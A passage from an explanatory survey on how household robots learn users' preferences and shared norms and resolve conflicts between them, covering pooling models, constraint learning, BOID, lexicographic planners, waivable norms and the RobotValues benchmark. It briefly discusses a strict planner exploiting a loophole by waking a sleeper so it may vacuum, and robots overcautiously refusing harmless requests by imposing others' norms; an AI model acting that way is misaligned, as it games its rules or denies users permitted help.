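Here n is the number of times the robot has seen Ana put eggs away. The sum a + b therefore sets the strength of the pooling. If it is infinite, Ana's behavior never counts, which gives one model for everyone. If it is zero, nothing else counts, which gives one model per person. If Ana always uses the pantry, the estimates are:

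| Model | Before any evidence | After 1 placement | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| One per person | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the survey recorded only one placement per household, the designer can't use it to choose between the two priors. The chance that a randomly chosen household's placement is in the fridge is the average of p, which is a/(a + b). This is 0.8 under both priors, so they give the same probability to any survey result, however many households are surveyed.

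A second placement from each household would. The chance that a household uses the fridge once and the pantry once is

2ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

which is 29% under Beta(8, 2) and 16% under Beta(0.8, 0.2). A few hundred households observed twice should therefore be enough to tell the priors apart. A company collecting data for household robots may learn more by returning to the same homes than by adding new ones.

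### Borrowing from similar people

Answers about different objects can also reveal what kind of user someone is, provided people who agree about one thing tend to agree about others. Collaborative filtering, the technique that shopping and film websites use for recommendations, relies on this. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied it to tidying. They collected ratings from over 1,200 people on whether pairs of groceries belong on the same shelf, from 0 (apart) to 1 (together). Their model predicts a user's rating of a pair as

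rating = μ + b_pair + b_user + s_pair · t_user

- μ is the average of all the ratings.
- b_pair is how much more or less than average people group this pair. It is high for salt and pepper and low for candy and vinegar.
- b_user is how much this user tends to group things in general.
- s_pair and t_user are short lists of numbers, three each in most of the experiments. Multiplying them item by item and adding up the results captures taste, such as whether someone sorts by shape or by function.

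The method picks the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of every b, s and t. For a user with no ratings, the penalty makes b_user and t_user zero, so the model predicts what people in general do. But the penalty is weak enough in Abdo and colleagues' usual setting that a single rating almost entirely overrides the general prediction for that pair. Other people's ratings inform a new user's predictions mainly through s_pair, the record of which pairs people tend to treat alike. To fit a new user's numbers quickly, the robot keeps s_pair fixed, which assumes that the earlier users are representative of the new one.

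In a smaller experiment, 15 people sorted 26 toys into up to six boxes. Some put all the building blocks together, while others separated standard bricks from car-shaped blocks. Given a person's ratings for some pairs of toys, collaborative filtering predicted the rest with an F-score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of about 0.98, compared with 0.89 for averaging everyone's ratings. Averaging works badly when people split into groups with opposite preferences, because a rating of 0.5 describes neither group. But the researchers had expanded the data by making 50 partial copies of each person's answers. If a participant's copies were still in the data during the test, predicting that person's ratings was easier than predicting a stranger's would be.

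*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers called a user vector. Its system, NeatNet, has two neural networks. One takes a scene that a user has arranged and produces the vector, and the other takes a vector and a set of objects and predicts where each object should go. A vector of zero represents a neutral preference, and training minimizes the error in the predicted positions plus a penalty for vectors far from zero.

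The researchers collected arrangements from 75 people, trained NeatNet on 67 of them and asked the other eight to score the results from 0 to 10. When NeatNet restored a scene that the user had already arranged, the average score was 8.76. With the user's vector set to zero, it was 3.63. That gap exaggerates the benefit of personalization, since a different method that produced neat arrangements without information about the user averaged 7.40 on the two realistic scenes, compared with 9.01 for NeatNet.

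Users' original arrangements scored 8.51 on average, but some users preferred NeatNet's version to their own. Kapelyukh and Johns explain that people place objects slightly carelessly, and NeatNet corrects this using what it has learned from others. A model trained on one person would copy that person's careless placements.

In another test, NeatNet had to place one missing item on a dining table. Its mean error for the fork was 1.2 cm, compared with 15.1 cm for the average position across users. That average position is probably between the places that left-handed and right-handed people choose. For the plate, which nearly everyone puts in the same spot, the average position was slightly more accurate than NeatNet, with a mean error of 1.6 cm rather than 2.0 cm.

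PREC, a coarser approach by Kim and colleagues, sorts users into a fixed number of groups and trains one model per group, so a company has only a few models to validate. With sparse and noisy feedback, PREC did better than both a single shared model and a separate model for each user. The tests used simulated walking and running robots, so they are only weak evidence about where a robot should put groceries.

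*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) describes APOLLO, a system that combines the two kinds of evidence by switching between them. APOLLO trains a small model from scratch for each user and environment, typically on five earlier arrangements, with no data from anyone else. For each object, this model assigns a probability to every possible place. If the gap between the two highest probabilities is below a threshold, APOLLO instead uses a language model to make the decision, drawing on general knowledge from that model's training.

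Unlike partial pooling, APOLLO follows one model or the other instead of combining their predictions. With the threshold of 0.15 that Collin and Ayub used in one test, if the personal model gives the pantry 0.50 and the fridge 0.30, APOLLO chooses the pantry, however unusual that choice is. If the figures are 0.45 and 0.40, APOLLO uses the language model's choice and ignores the pantry's slight lead. A personal model based on very little data can also be confident and wrong, in which case APOLLO doesn't use the language model.

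On a benchmark with 72 users, APOLLO's placement accuracy was 61%, compared with 59% for either the personal model or the language model alone. Its main benefit was using the language model for only 23% of objects. Collin and Ayub also tested it on artificial users, generated by a language model, who want some objects left unplaced. For these users, the language model was better than the personal model at choosing places (30% against 17%) but worse at identifying which objects to leave unplaced (22% against 56%). APOLLO scored between them on both measures.

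### The same reasons with different weights

People may also share their reasons for putting things in certain places but differ in how much each reason matters to them. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, proposed four reasons:

- Spatial practicality: the object fits naturally there.
- Habitual convenience: things in frequent use are easy to reach.
- Semantic coherence: things that people use together are near each other.
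- Commonsense appropriateness: the object is where most people would expect it.

They combine the reasons in a weighted sum, like the reward that Merker and colleagues use. Each reason gives an arrangement a score from 0 to 1, using the same formula for everybody, but each user has their own weights.

In their online study, 63 people arranged objects in a kitchen and a living room, then rated how far statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine" applied to them. The arrangements differed a great deal. The researchers measured overlap as the number of object-and-place pairs two people shared, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both arrangements. The average was 0.27, so two people on average put roughly 40% of the objects in the same place. Overlap was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22).

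Higher ratings for the first three reasons were associated with greater satisfaction with the arrangement. The relationship for common sense was too uncertain to count as a finding. Fashae and colleagues suggest that common sense may act as a filter, ruling out places such as the counter for perishable food, and that the choice among the remaining places then depends on the other reasons.

A filter would be safer than a weight, because their idea of common sense covers both typical preferences, such as avoiding placements that others would find unusual, and norms, such as keeping cleaning chemicals away from food. If a single weight covered both, lowering it for a user who doesn't care what visitors think of her shelves would also make the robot more likely to put bleach near food.

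The researchers then gave a planner the weights of four participants and had it predict a second arrangement by each. It put between 40% and 90% of objects in the right place. It was least accurate for the person with four equal weights, but both kitchen scores were higher than both living-room scores, so the room may explain the differences.

### What behavior cannot separate

Fashae and colleagues obtained people's weights from a questionnaire. A robot that only watches people has to infer both what they share and how they differ, and more data of the same kind may not be enough. Write person i's reward for a plan ξ as a shared part plus a personal part:

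Rᵢ(ξ) = S(ξ) + Pᵢ(ξ)

Now add any amount c(ξ) to the shared part and subtract it from everyone's personal part:

[S(ξ) + c(ξ)] + [Pᵢ(ξ) − c(ξ)] = Rᵢ(ξ)

The total is the same for every person and every plan, so everyone behaves exactly as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that putting the eggs in the fridge rather than the pantry is worth −2 to Ana, +4 to Ben and +4 to their lodger. All of these splits fit:

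| Shared part | Ana's part | Ben's part | Lodger's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| 0 | −2 | +4 | +4 |
| 10 | −12 | −6 | −6 |

In the second row, people have different tastes and no shared norm. The third looks like a strong norm in favor of the fridge, combined with a private dislike of the fridge in all three people. Watching where they put their eggs, even for years, would never show which row is right.

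The usual solution is to center the personal parts by requiring them to add up to zero. The shared part is then the average of everyone's rewards, (−2 + 4 + 4)/3 = 2, and only the first row satisfies this. Penalizing large personal parts has a similar effect. The squares of the personal parts add up to 24 in the first row, 36 in the second and 216 in the third, so a method that minimizes this sum also selects the first. The penalties in collaborative filtering and NeatNet tend to have the same effect.

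Centering makes the answer unique only by defining the shared part, S, as the average. If the lodger moves out, S drops from 2 to 1, although no rule about eggs has changed. S is therefore a typical preference, even if a designer labels it "the norm".

### Shared constraints from varied tasks

Hard constraints raise a similar problem. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, point out that if a constraint is modeled as a penalty, a person's choice of route doesn't reveal whether they were avoiding the penalty or would have preferred that route anyway. They therefore assume that the quantity the person is trying to minimize in each task, such as time, is already known. If the person passes up a physically possible route that would have reduced that quantity further, that route must break some rule.

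Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, develop this idea. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up, so their method looks for one constraint that fits many tasks. The robot has expert demonstrations of each task and knows its reward. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the constraint.
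2. For each task, find the behavior that earns the most reward without breaking the guessed constraint.
3. Compare this with the demonstrations, and choose a new constraint that penalizes the robot's behavior as heavily as possible while still allowing what the experts did.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The variety of tasks is essential. Ana went to the garage for scissors when there was a nearer pair in Ben's room. From that trip alone, a robot might conclude that every place she didn't go is forbidden, including the hall closet and the study. When she later gets a towel from the closet and a lamp from the study, the robot can infer that those places are allowed. Ben's room might still be forbidden, and this is more likely if she keeps avoiding it when going there would save her time.

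Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so broke the constraint, and their method had to learn where the walls were from demonstrations of ten routes. Given only one route, the method inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the other routes. Learning a constraint from each route separately and then averaging the ten results also failed. The method recovered roughly the right maze only when it fitted a single constraint to all ten routes at once.

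Even so, recovering a constraint exactly takes a great deal of data. Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many distinct demonstrations as there are combinations of situation and action, and in each one the expert could have gained more reward by breaking the rule. They also prove a weaker result that is more useful in practice. Given enough tasks drawn independently from one distribution, the robot will, on average, do nearly as well as the experts on new tasks from that distribution.

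It is tempting to replace the ten tasks with ten people and call whatever constraint they share a norm. That would require several further assumptions:

- The robot knows each person's own reward. But this includes the personal preferences it is trying to learn, so the problem of separating the two parts returns.
- The same constraint applies to everyone. Ben may enter his own room, and the family next door may not mind who enters theirs.
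- People's wishes vary, and some of them would gain by breaking the rule. Someone who never needs anything from Ben's room provides no evidence by staying out of it.
- The next person resembles the earlier ones.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. A designer could weaken it by learning what Ana likes in situations where no norm is likely to apply, and using those preferences to interpret what she does elsewhere. The robot could also ask her why she went to the garage.

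### When everyone does the same thing

Suppose all of these assumptions hold, except that the robot's model of people's rewards is incomplete. Ana, Ben and the lodger all avoid the cellar because the stairs are steep, even when the nearest lightbulb is down there. A robot that assumes people care only about saving time would infer that the cellar is forbidden. But nobody would object if Ben went down there, so a constraint that fits everyone's behavior is only a possible norm.

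Averaging over many homes can also hide norms. Imagine that half of all households forbid shoes indoors and the rest don't care. A model with a shared part and a personal part will find only a weak shared tendency and will store the rest as Ana's personal preference, although it is a rule of her house. The model needs another level:

Rᵢ(ξ) = S(ξ) + H(ξ) + Pᵢ(ξ)

where H is common to the people in one home. If the robot has only ever watched Ana, it can estimate H + P for her but can't separate them. Watching Ben helps, but if both of them take their shoes off, they may simply both like clean floors.

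### What pooling costs an unusual user

If the robot has the right prior, partial pooling reduces mistakes on average, but some people may still be worse off. Take 100 made-up households, of which 80 always keep their eggs in the fridge and 20 always keep them in the pantry. The robot puts each new box in the place it thinks more likely, tosses a coin if there is a tie, and learns from the user's correction. Over the first ten boxes in each home, the expected number of mistakes is:

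| Model | In the 80 fridge households | In the 20 pantry households |
|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0 | 200 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0 | 130 |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 20 |
| One per person | 40 | 10 |

Beta(0.8, 0.2) suits this divided population and leads to the fewest mistakes overall. But the pantry households would be better off without pooling, because the robot always gets their first box wrong with it and only half the time without it. Under Beta(8, 2), Ana would have to move her eggs at least six times before the robot stopped favoring the fridge. A designer who had surveyed each home only once couldn't have known which of these priors to use.

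The table also assumes that Ana corrects every mistake. If she gives up after the third box and leaves later boxes of eggs in the fridge, the robot may count each one as new evidence that she likes them there.

Some unusual preferences reflect physical needs. A person who can't reach the top shelf may not be able to use the usual place for a glass. One of the ten artificial profiles in Collin and Ayub's test keeps everything on low and middle surfaces within easy reach, as someone who uses a wheelchair might. For this profile, the personal model alone scored 31%, and consulting the language model lowered the score to 29%. The difference is small and the users are artificial, but the personal model also did better alone for three of the other nine profiles.

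## Conflicts between a user's wishes, shared norms and other people

Even a robot that knows Ana's preferences and her household's norms has to decide what to do when they conflict. The answer depends largely on who stands to lose:

- Ana's wish may conflict with a norm that protects nobody else. She is eating alone and asks for ice cream before dinner, although her family expects people to eat dinner first.
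- Her wish may conflict with a norm that protects another person. She asks the robot to vacuum the kitchen while Ben is asleep in the next room.
- Ana and Ben may have opposed preferences. She wants the living-room lamp bright so that she can sew, and he wants it dim so that he can watch a film.

The same request can fall under different cases in different circumstances. If the household expects quiet at 3 a.m. but not at 3 p.m., Ben's objection to the vacuum cleaner rests on a norm at night and is only a preference in the afternoon. Some norms protect the user herself. If Ana asks for salty soup against her doctor's advice, the robot might remind her of the advice but doesn't need anyone else's permission to bring the soup.

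### Obligations before desires, or the reverse

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) is the classic formal treatment of such conflicts. It describes a software agent with beliefs, obligations, intentions (what the agent has already decided to do) and desires, and lists fifteen ways these can conflict. For example, someone's desire to smoke can conflict with an obligation not to smoke in the office. Two obligations can also conflict, as when an honest answer would be impolite.

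Each component contains rules of the form "if a, then w". The agent decides what to pursue as follows:

1. It starts with a set of observed facts, E.
2. It looks for rules whose condition is in E and whose conclusion doesn't contradict E.
3. It applies the rule with the highest priority and adds the conclusion to E.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no rule adds anything, then passes E to a planner.

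The order of an agent's components sets its priorities. Four components can go in 24 orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that start with beliefs, because an agent that ranks desires above beliefs engages in wishful thinking. The agent is "social" if it ranks obligations above desires, as in three of the six orders, and "selfish" if it does the reverse. In *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, Dastani and van der Torre (2002) likewise classify agents by how they resolve these conflicts.

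In Ana's kitchen, the obligation could be "if Ben is asleep, don't vacuum", and the desire would be her request. A social agent applies the obligation first, which blocks the request, while a selfish agent does the reverse.

The wording of the rules can change the agent's plan. Suppose the obligation is "if Ben is asleep, make no noise", and the agent believes "if I vacuum, there will be noise". When Ben is asleep, the social agent adds "no noise" to E. Nothing in E contradicts vacuuming, so the agent adds that too. The belief about noise can't then apply, because E already contains "no noise", and the agent plans to vacuum without making noise. To prevent this, the designer has to write the belief in the other direction as well, as "if there is to be no noise, there can be no vacuuming".

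Broersen and colleagues recognized that an agent should consider all the effects of a choice before committing to it. In an example they borrow, Al has promised incompatible favors to Bob and Chris, and must tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's favor. The duty to tell Bob doesn't exist until Al decides to let him down, but it should affect the decision. The fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete outcomes and then selects one. A robot that has promised its afternoon to both Ana and Ben would need to do the same.

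BOID doesn't fit a home very well, though. The robot has no desires of its own, so the designer has to enter Ana's requests as desires. If Ben's requests are entered as desires too, the order of the components can't settle a conflict between his requests and Ana's, because both are in the same component. BOID also has no way to mark whom an obligation protects, so a social robot would refuse Ana ice cream as firmly as it refuses to wake Ben, while a selfish one would agree to both. The rules have no strengths either. Broersen and colleagues mention attaching gains and losses to them, but leave this to further research.

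### Vacuuming while Ben sleeps

Suppose that vacuuming now is worth 6 to Ana and costs Ben 4, that waiting is worth 0 to both, and that the household expects quiet while someone is asleep. The planner could rank the two plans in three ways:

- Norms first, and preferences within them. The planner rejects any plan that breaks a norm if another plan doesn't, and uses preferences only to choose among the rest.
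- A weighted sum. The planner adds up everyone's gains and losses.
- A norm that the protected person may waive. The norm comes first unless Ben has released the robot from it.

If Ben's cost stays at 4 whatever he has said, the results are:

| Ranking rule | Ben has said nothing | Ben agreed beforehand | Ben refused beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms first | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Vacuum | Vacuum | Vacuum |
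| Norm that Ben may waive | Wait | Vacuum | Wait |

Only the waivable norm makes the robot respond to what Ben has said.

A planner that puts norms first chooses the plan with the fewest breaches and considers benefit only to break ties. If each plan is scored as (breaches, benefit), vacuuming scores (1, 6) and waiting scores (0, 0). Waiting wins, and would still win if the benefit of vacuuming were 600. This is called a lexicographic order, because a dictionary also sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a condition under which no single reward number can represent a person's priorities, so a planner needs an ordered list of numbers instead. It also proves that in this setting there is still one fixed policy that is optimal from every starting point.

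*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for ranking moral requirements above a user's instructions in this way. In its example, a robot may refuse to take the car and fetch a coffee if doing so would violate the requirement not to kill. Few people would disagree about that case, but a nap is a much weaker reason for a rule that no benefit can outweigh.

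Uncertainty makes this worse. If the robot assigns a 1% chance to Ben being asleep, vacuuming has 0.01 expected breaches and waiting has none, so the robot waits. It would hardly ever vacuum while Ben was at home. A designer can set the robot to ignore chances below, say, 5%, but that lets convenience outweigh a small risk of breaking the norm.

The order can also change with the situation. If Ana drops a glass, clearing up the broken glass should come before Ben's sleep. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) presents a planner for such cases, tested on a mobile robot. It computes a separate policy for each context and combines them so that the robot doesn't get stuck in a loop when the context changes. The paper acknowledges that deciding which objective comes first in each context is an ethical choice.

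A strict planner may also exploit loopholes. If the rule is only that the robot mustn't vacuum while Ben is asleep, the robot could wake him first. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* addresses a related trick by defining an agent that considers whether it was responsible for a norm being overridden.

### Adding up gains and losses

The weighted sum gives 6 − 4 = 2, so the robot vacuums. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding up in this way, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, that the robot's do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose also that the robot prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody else does. Then its utility must have the form

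U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where each U is one person's utility and each w is a fixed weight. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately for equal ones, on the grounds that someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should give each an equal chance. For the kitchen, the robot vacuums unless Ben's weight is more than 1.5 times Ana's.

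This requires Ana's 6 and Ben's 4 to be on the same scale, which is hard to arrange outside an invented example. If the robot asks each of them for a number from 0 to 10, Ana's may be higher only because she tends to give high numbers. Once she knows how the robot decides, she can also say 10 to get her way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any comparison between people needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply. They don't claim that such comparisons are always impossible; one person's severe illness, for example, plainly matters more than another's annoyance at wearing a mask.

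Even if the numbers are perfectly accurate, the same person can lose every time. If Ben works nights and naps every afternoon, he never gets an undisturbed nap. After 30 days, Ana has gained 180 and Ben has lost 120, so the total has still risen by 60.

A designer could add a penalty of 3 for breaking the norm, as Oldenburg and Tan do, and the robot would then wait. But as with the penalty on Ben's door, a large enough benefit would still outweigh it. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) also ranks norms by numerical weights, and the designer has to find weights that produce the intended priorities.

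### Letting Ben decide

A waivable norm suits this case best, because the person who would lose sleep decides whether to accept the loss. It also lets Ana and Ben bargain. If Ana offers to do Ben's share of the washing-up, a loss of 5 for her and a gain of 5 for him, both end up ahead by 1. As with the weighted sum, the vacuuming goes ahead because Ana gains more from it than Ben loses, but now Ben gets part of the gain.

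Ben is asleep and asking him would wake him, so the robot needs his answer in advance. But he may not answer freely. If Ana owns the house and Ben rents a room, he may not feel able to refuse, and if the robot asks every day, he may give in because it keeps asking. If the lodger is asleep too, both have to agree, and a sleeping baby can't give permission at all.

The robot can often avoid the choice. Suppose sweeping quietly is worth 3 to Ana and 0 to Ben. The total of 3 is higher than the 2 from vacuuming, so if Ben hasn't said anything, the robot sweeps under all three rules. A planner that considers only "vacuum" and "wait" will find many more conflicts than the household has.

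### When no norm settles it

The lamp is different because neither Ana nor Ben has a right to a particular brightness that the other could infringe, so nobody's permission settles the matter. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose that the robot weigh the reasons people give. They count it as a conflict if one person wants an option that another rejects, or if two people want different options or reject different options.

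Their system treats each option, each reason and each relevant observation as an argument with a starting score τ between 0 and 1. The options all start with equal scores. Arguments can support or attack one another. If E is the total strength of an argument's supporters minus that of its attackers, its final strength is

τ + (1 − τ) · E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive, and
τ − τ · E² / (1 + E²) otherwise.

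Suppose a robot is choosing between keeping a lamp "bright" and making it "dim", and both options start with a strength of 0.5. Ana's reason, that she can't see her stitches, has a strength of 0.6 and supports "bright". Ben's reason, that the lamp reflects off the screen, has a strength of 0.5 and supports "dim". The final strengths are 0.63 for "bright" and 0.60 for "dim", so the lamp stays bright. When Ana puts her sewing away, her reason no longer applies, "bright" falls back to 0.5, and the robot dims the lamp. If two options tie, the robot can ask for more reasons.

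Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that assesses frail older people. A caregiver and the person in their care disagree over whether to repeat a physical test. The person may say that they don't feel safe, and the robot may notice a risk of falling. Recording reasons like these lets the robot explain its decision, which is an advantage over adding two numbers together.

But the method favors whoever gives more reasons. If Ben adds a second reason with a strength of 0.5, "dim" rises to 0.75. This may be tolerable for a lamp, but it would be a bad way to decide whether the robot may enter Ben's bedroom, because Ana could get it inside by thinking of enough arguments. Language models also have trouble with conflicts between people. On LUDIUS, every frontier model that Kim and colleagues tested did worst in the episodes about managing several people.

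### Whether the user's wishes should prevail at home

A simpler design lets the user decide. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that is taking an apple to the sink when it finds another person washing their hands there. It could wait, look for another sink, ask its user for help, or tell the person to leave. Li and colleagues consider the last option best if the user is in a hurry. In their system, the user chooses responses to 20 such conflicts in advance and rates how urgent each one is. A language model then predicts what the user would want in a new case. The system doesn't collect the preferences of the person at the sink.

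One argument for a design like this runs as follows:

1. Ana is entitled to decide what happens in her own home.
2. The robot acts on her behalf, so it may do anything there that she may do herself.
3. If the robot refuses a request because of a norm, it puts someone else's judgment in place of hers.
4. Nobody is better placed than Ana to judge what is best in her home.
5. Therefore, when her wishes conflict with a norm, the robot should follow her wishes.

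The first premise is plausible if Ana lives alone, but she shares her home with Ben, who has the same entitlement. Buying the robot gives Ana a say over when it runs and who may use it, but no new rights over Ben. Paying a cleaner wouldn't entitle her to send the cleaner into his room either.

The second premise can be false even when Ana herself has permission. Ben may be happy for her to come into his room to borrow a book, but not want a machine with a camera in there. He can extend his permission to the robot, but the robot shouldn't assume that he has.

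The third premise contains the best point in the argument. A robot's norms often come from a manufacturer or from what most people in a survey said, and either may be wrong about Ana's home. A robot that refuses to bring ice cream before dinner is imposing other people's table manners on someone who is eating alone. Keeping quiet for Ben is different because the robot is replacing Ana's judgment with Ben's judgment about his own sleep.

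The fourth premise holds for Ana's eggs but not for Ben's nap. Ana knows how much the vacuuming matters to her, but Ben knows better than she does how hard it is for him to get back to sleep.

The argument supports the narrower conclusion that Ana's wishes should prevail when nobody else has a legitimate claim. That covers the ice cream, the unusual place for the eggs, and probably the salty soup. Irritation alone isn't a legitimate claim, so Ana's wishes should prevail even if Ben is irritated just by knowing that she eats dessert first. A defender could object that almost anything affects someone in this way, but if irritation counted as a claim, nobody who shared a home could have preferences of their own.

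### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, and that a user's preferences can't replace those standards. People's preferences change and conflict with one another, and some are unacceptable. In those cases, an assistant needs another basis for deciding how to help.

They suggest that a good assistant admits that it may not know what the person wants, and doesn't assume that a preference in one situation holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person choose instead of deciding which option is best. It pays attention to the values behind a request, which can matter more than the request itself. It also respects other people. If someone wants to hurt another person out of anger, the assistant might try to talk them out of it, and it might refuse to do the harm itself.

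On this view, a robot that keeps quiet for Ben is doing a household assistant's job properly, not disobeying Ana in favor of a rival user. It should still promote Ana's interests in particular, but only within limits that protect everyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also leave room for ordinary preference learning. In narrow contexts such as buying groceries, people are willing to trade quality against cost, so a single reward can work well. Ana's pantry is one such context.

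The obvious objection is that "good assistant" is vague. The American and Chinese survey respondents disagreed about whether a robot should be honest or tactful about an outfit, and each group could say that a good assistant would do as they preferred. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people have to negotiate the standards, but expect this to be easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where people haven't agreed, designers could ask what they would have agreed to. In a home, the people concerned can discuss the standards together. If they never do, the robot will follow the manufacturer's idea of a good assistant, as the defender of Ana's authority feared.

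Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss giving some people a veto, such as copyright holders whose work most users would like an AI system to copy, or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. In the kitchen example, these two rules can lead to different actions. If Ana counts a dirty floor as a loss of 6, her objection to waiting is stronger than Ben's objection to the noise, so the robot would vacuum under the second rule, but a veto for Ben would prevent it. Such a veto therefore needs a better justification than the strength of Ben's feelings, and the norm about sleep provides one.

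### Rules that people set and revise

If Ben can waive a norm, the robot has to keep track of what he has allowed, and he may change his mind. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) studies this problem for private information. In its example, Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she allows it to tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. Later, she requires it to share her health conditions with her children.

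Before the agent carries out a plan, it checks whether the person concerned permits it. The main rules for combining what a person has said are:

- A later permission makes an exception to a broader prohibition. Karli's husband can learn about her prescriptions but not the rest of her records.
- A later prohibition cancels any permission that falls entirely within it. If Karli again says not to share her medical records, her husband and children lose their access.
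- A narrow prohibition makes an exception to a broader permission, whichever came first.
- If a permission and a prohibition only partly overlap, the prohibition wins where they do, whichever came first.

The agent also needs a default for when someone has said nothing. Olson and colleagues recommend assuming that sensitive actions, such as sharing personal information, are forbidden and that simple ones, such as walking, are allowed. Even the statement that the agent "must" share something only permits it to do so, and doesn't require it to go and find Karli's children.

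Under the third rule, if Karli has said not to tell her husband about her prescriptions and later says, "You may share my medical records," he still won't be told about the prescriptions. To allow that, she has to give a permission as specific as the prohibition. This caution is sensible for medical records because telling someone too much is harder to undo than telling them too little.

Olson and colleagues call these statements norms, but they are Karli's own decisions under a shared norm of privacy. Ben could set rules about his sleep in the same way. He could say, "Don't vacuum while I'm asleep," then allow it in the kitchen on Saturdays, and later ask for no noise before ten. The robot would then vacuum the kitchen on Saturdays after ten, even if he was still in bed.

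The researchers built these rules into SocialBot, which chats with people about their tastes in food, drink and academic subjects. They tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues that covered the different types of conflict, and it answered correctly in all of them. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids SocialBot to share his taste in drinks with Socrates, and then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should answer that it can't say.

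That is strong evidence that the program follows its own rules, but the dialogues involve only one kind of action and no real conversations. SocialBot's replies can also give away that a secret exists. If Plato has told it nothing, it answers Socrates "I don't know", but if Plato has told it something private, it answers that it can't say, so Socrates learns that there is a secret. SocialBot also consults only one person's rules at a time. If Ana says that the robot may tell visitors about the couple's holiday plans and Ben says that it may not, nothing in the system combines the two answers.

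### Overriding a robot's defaults

Planners that run on vision-language models usually rely on tendencies from training rather than an explicit ranking rule, and a user who disagrees with those tendencies has to override them with instructions. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests how well this works. Its benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 household scenes, each with an image, a description of the robot's task and several possible actions that favor different values. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman crouches against the wall in tears. The robot could mop up the water so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her.

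The researchers first asked ten models to choose the most appropriate action, and sorted the choices by value. The models tended to choose actions that favored safety or fit in with people's routines, and less often chose actions that protected privacy. In the example of Ben's door, a robot with these defaults might well go in to check on him when he only wanted to be alone.

Then the researchers told the models which value to prioritize. The models picked a correct action 65% to 80% of the time when this was the value behind their default choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it was a different value. Choosing at random would have been correct about 20% of the time.

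The instruction, or plain inconsistency, sometimes moved the models away from their defaults, but seldom to the right action. A model that always repeated its default would have scored 100% when the values matched and 0% when they didn't. The models failed partly because they didn't always identify which value an action served. But even when they did, they chose correctly in only 16% to 29% of the conflicting cases. For example, a model could correctly identify that an action protects privacy, be instructed to prioritize privacy, and still choose a different action.

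Training can fix much of this. After Han and colleagues fine-tuned one small model on part of the benchmark, its accuracy on conflicting cases in the remaining scenes rose from 18% to 78%. On a separate set of text questions about values, the same training raised accuracy only from 48% to 54%, so most of the improvement may not carry over to very different situations. Most of the ten models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results raise concerns about the models people actually put in robots but don't show how the strongest current models would do.

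They show even less about what real users want. Language models wrote the scenes, the possible actions and the reactions of the people involved. The researchers based the characters on World Values Survey respondents from 64 countries, but none of those respondents judged the scenes. Perhaps most people would agree with the models that safety should usually come before privacy. Ben is also unlikely to say anything as abstract as "prioritize privacy". He would tell the robot to stay out when his door is closed, and a model might follow that instruction either more or less reliably.

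RobotValues also counts following the instruction as a success, regardless of whose interests are at stake. The researchers removed actions that overlooked major safety concerns, so obedience shouldn't do serious harm in these scenes. In a home, though, Ben can choose to put efficiency ahead of his own privacy, but Ana can't make that choice for him.

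## Testing plans against shared norms

Ana asks the robot to clear the table, and ten minutes later the table is clear and Ben's mug is in his room. The robot may have knocked and handed him the mug, or it may have walked in on him while he was getting dressed. Every object ends up in the same place either way, so a test that checks only the final state of the house gives both plans the same result.

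### Scoring the goal and the norm separately

A test that covers norms has to examine the robot's actions as well as their result. It can give each plan one score for reaching the goal and another for norm compliance. The goal score matters because a robot that never moves would comply with many norms, such as not taking people's belongings or entering their rooms, but would fail at a task like clearing plates from a table.

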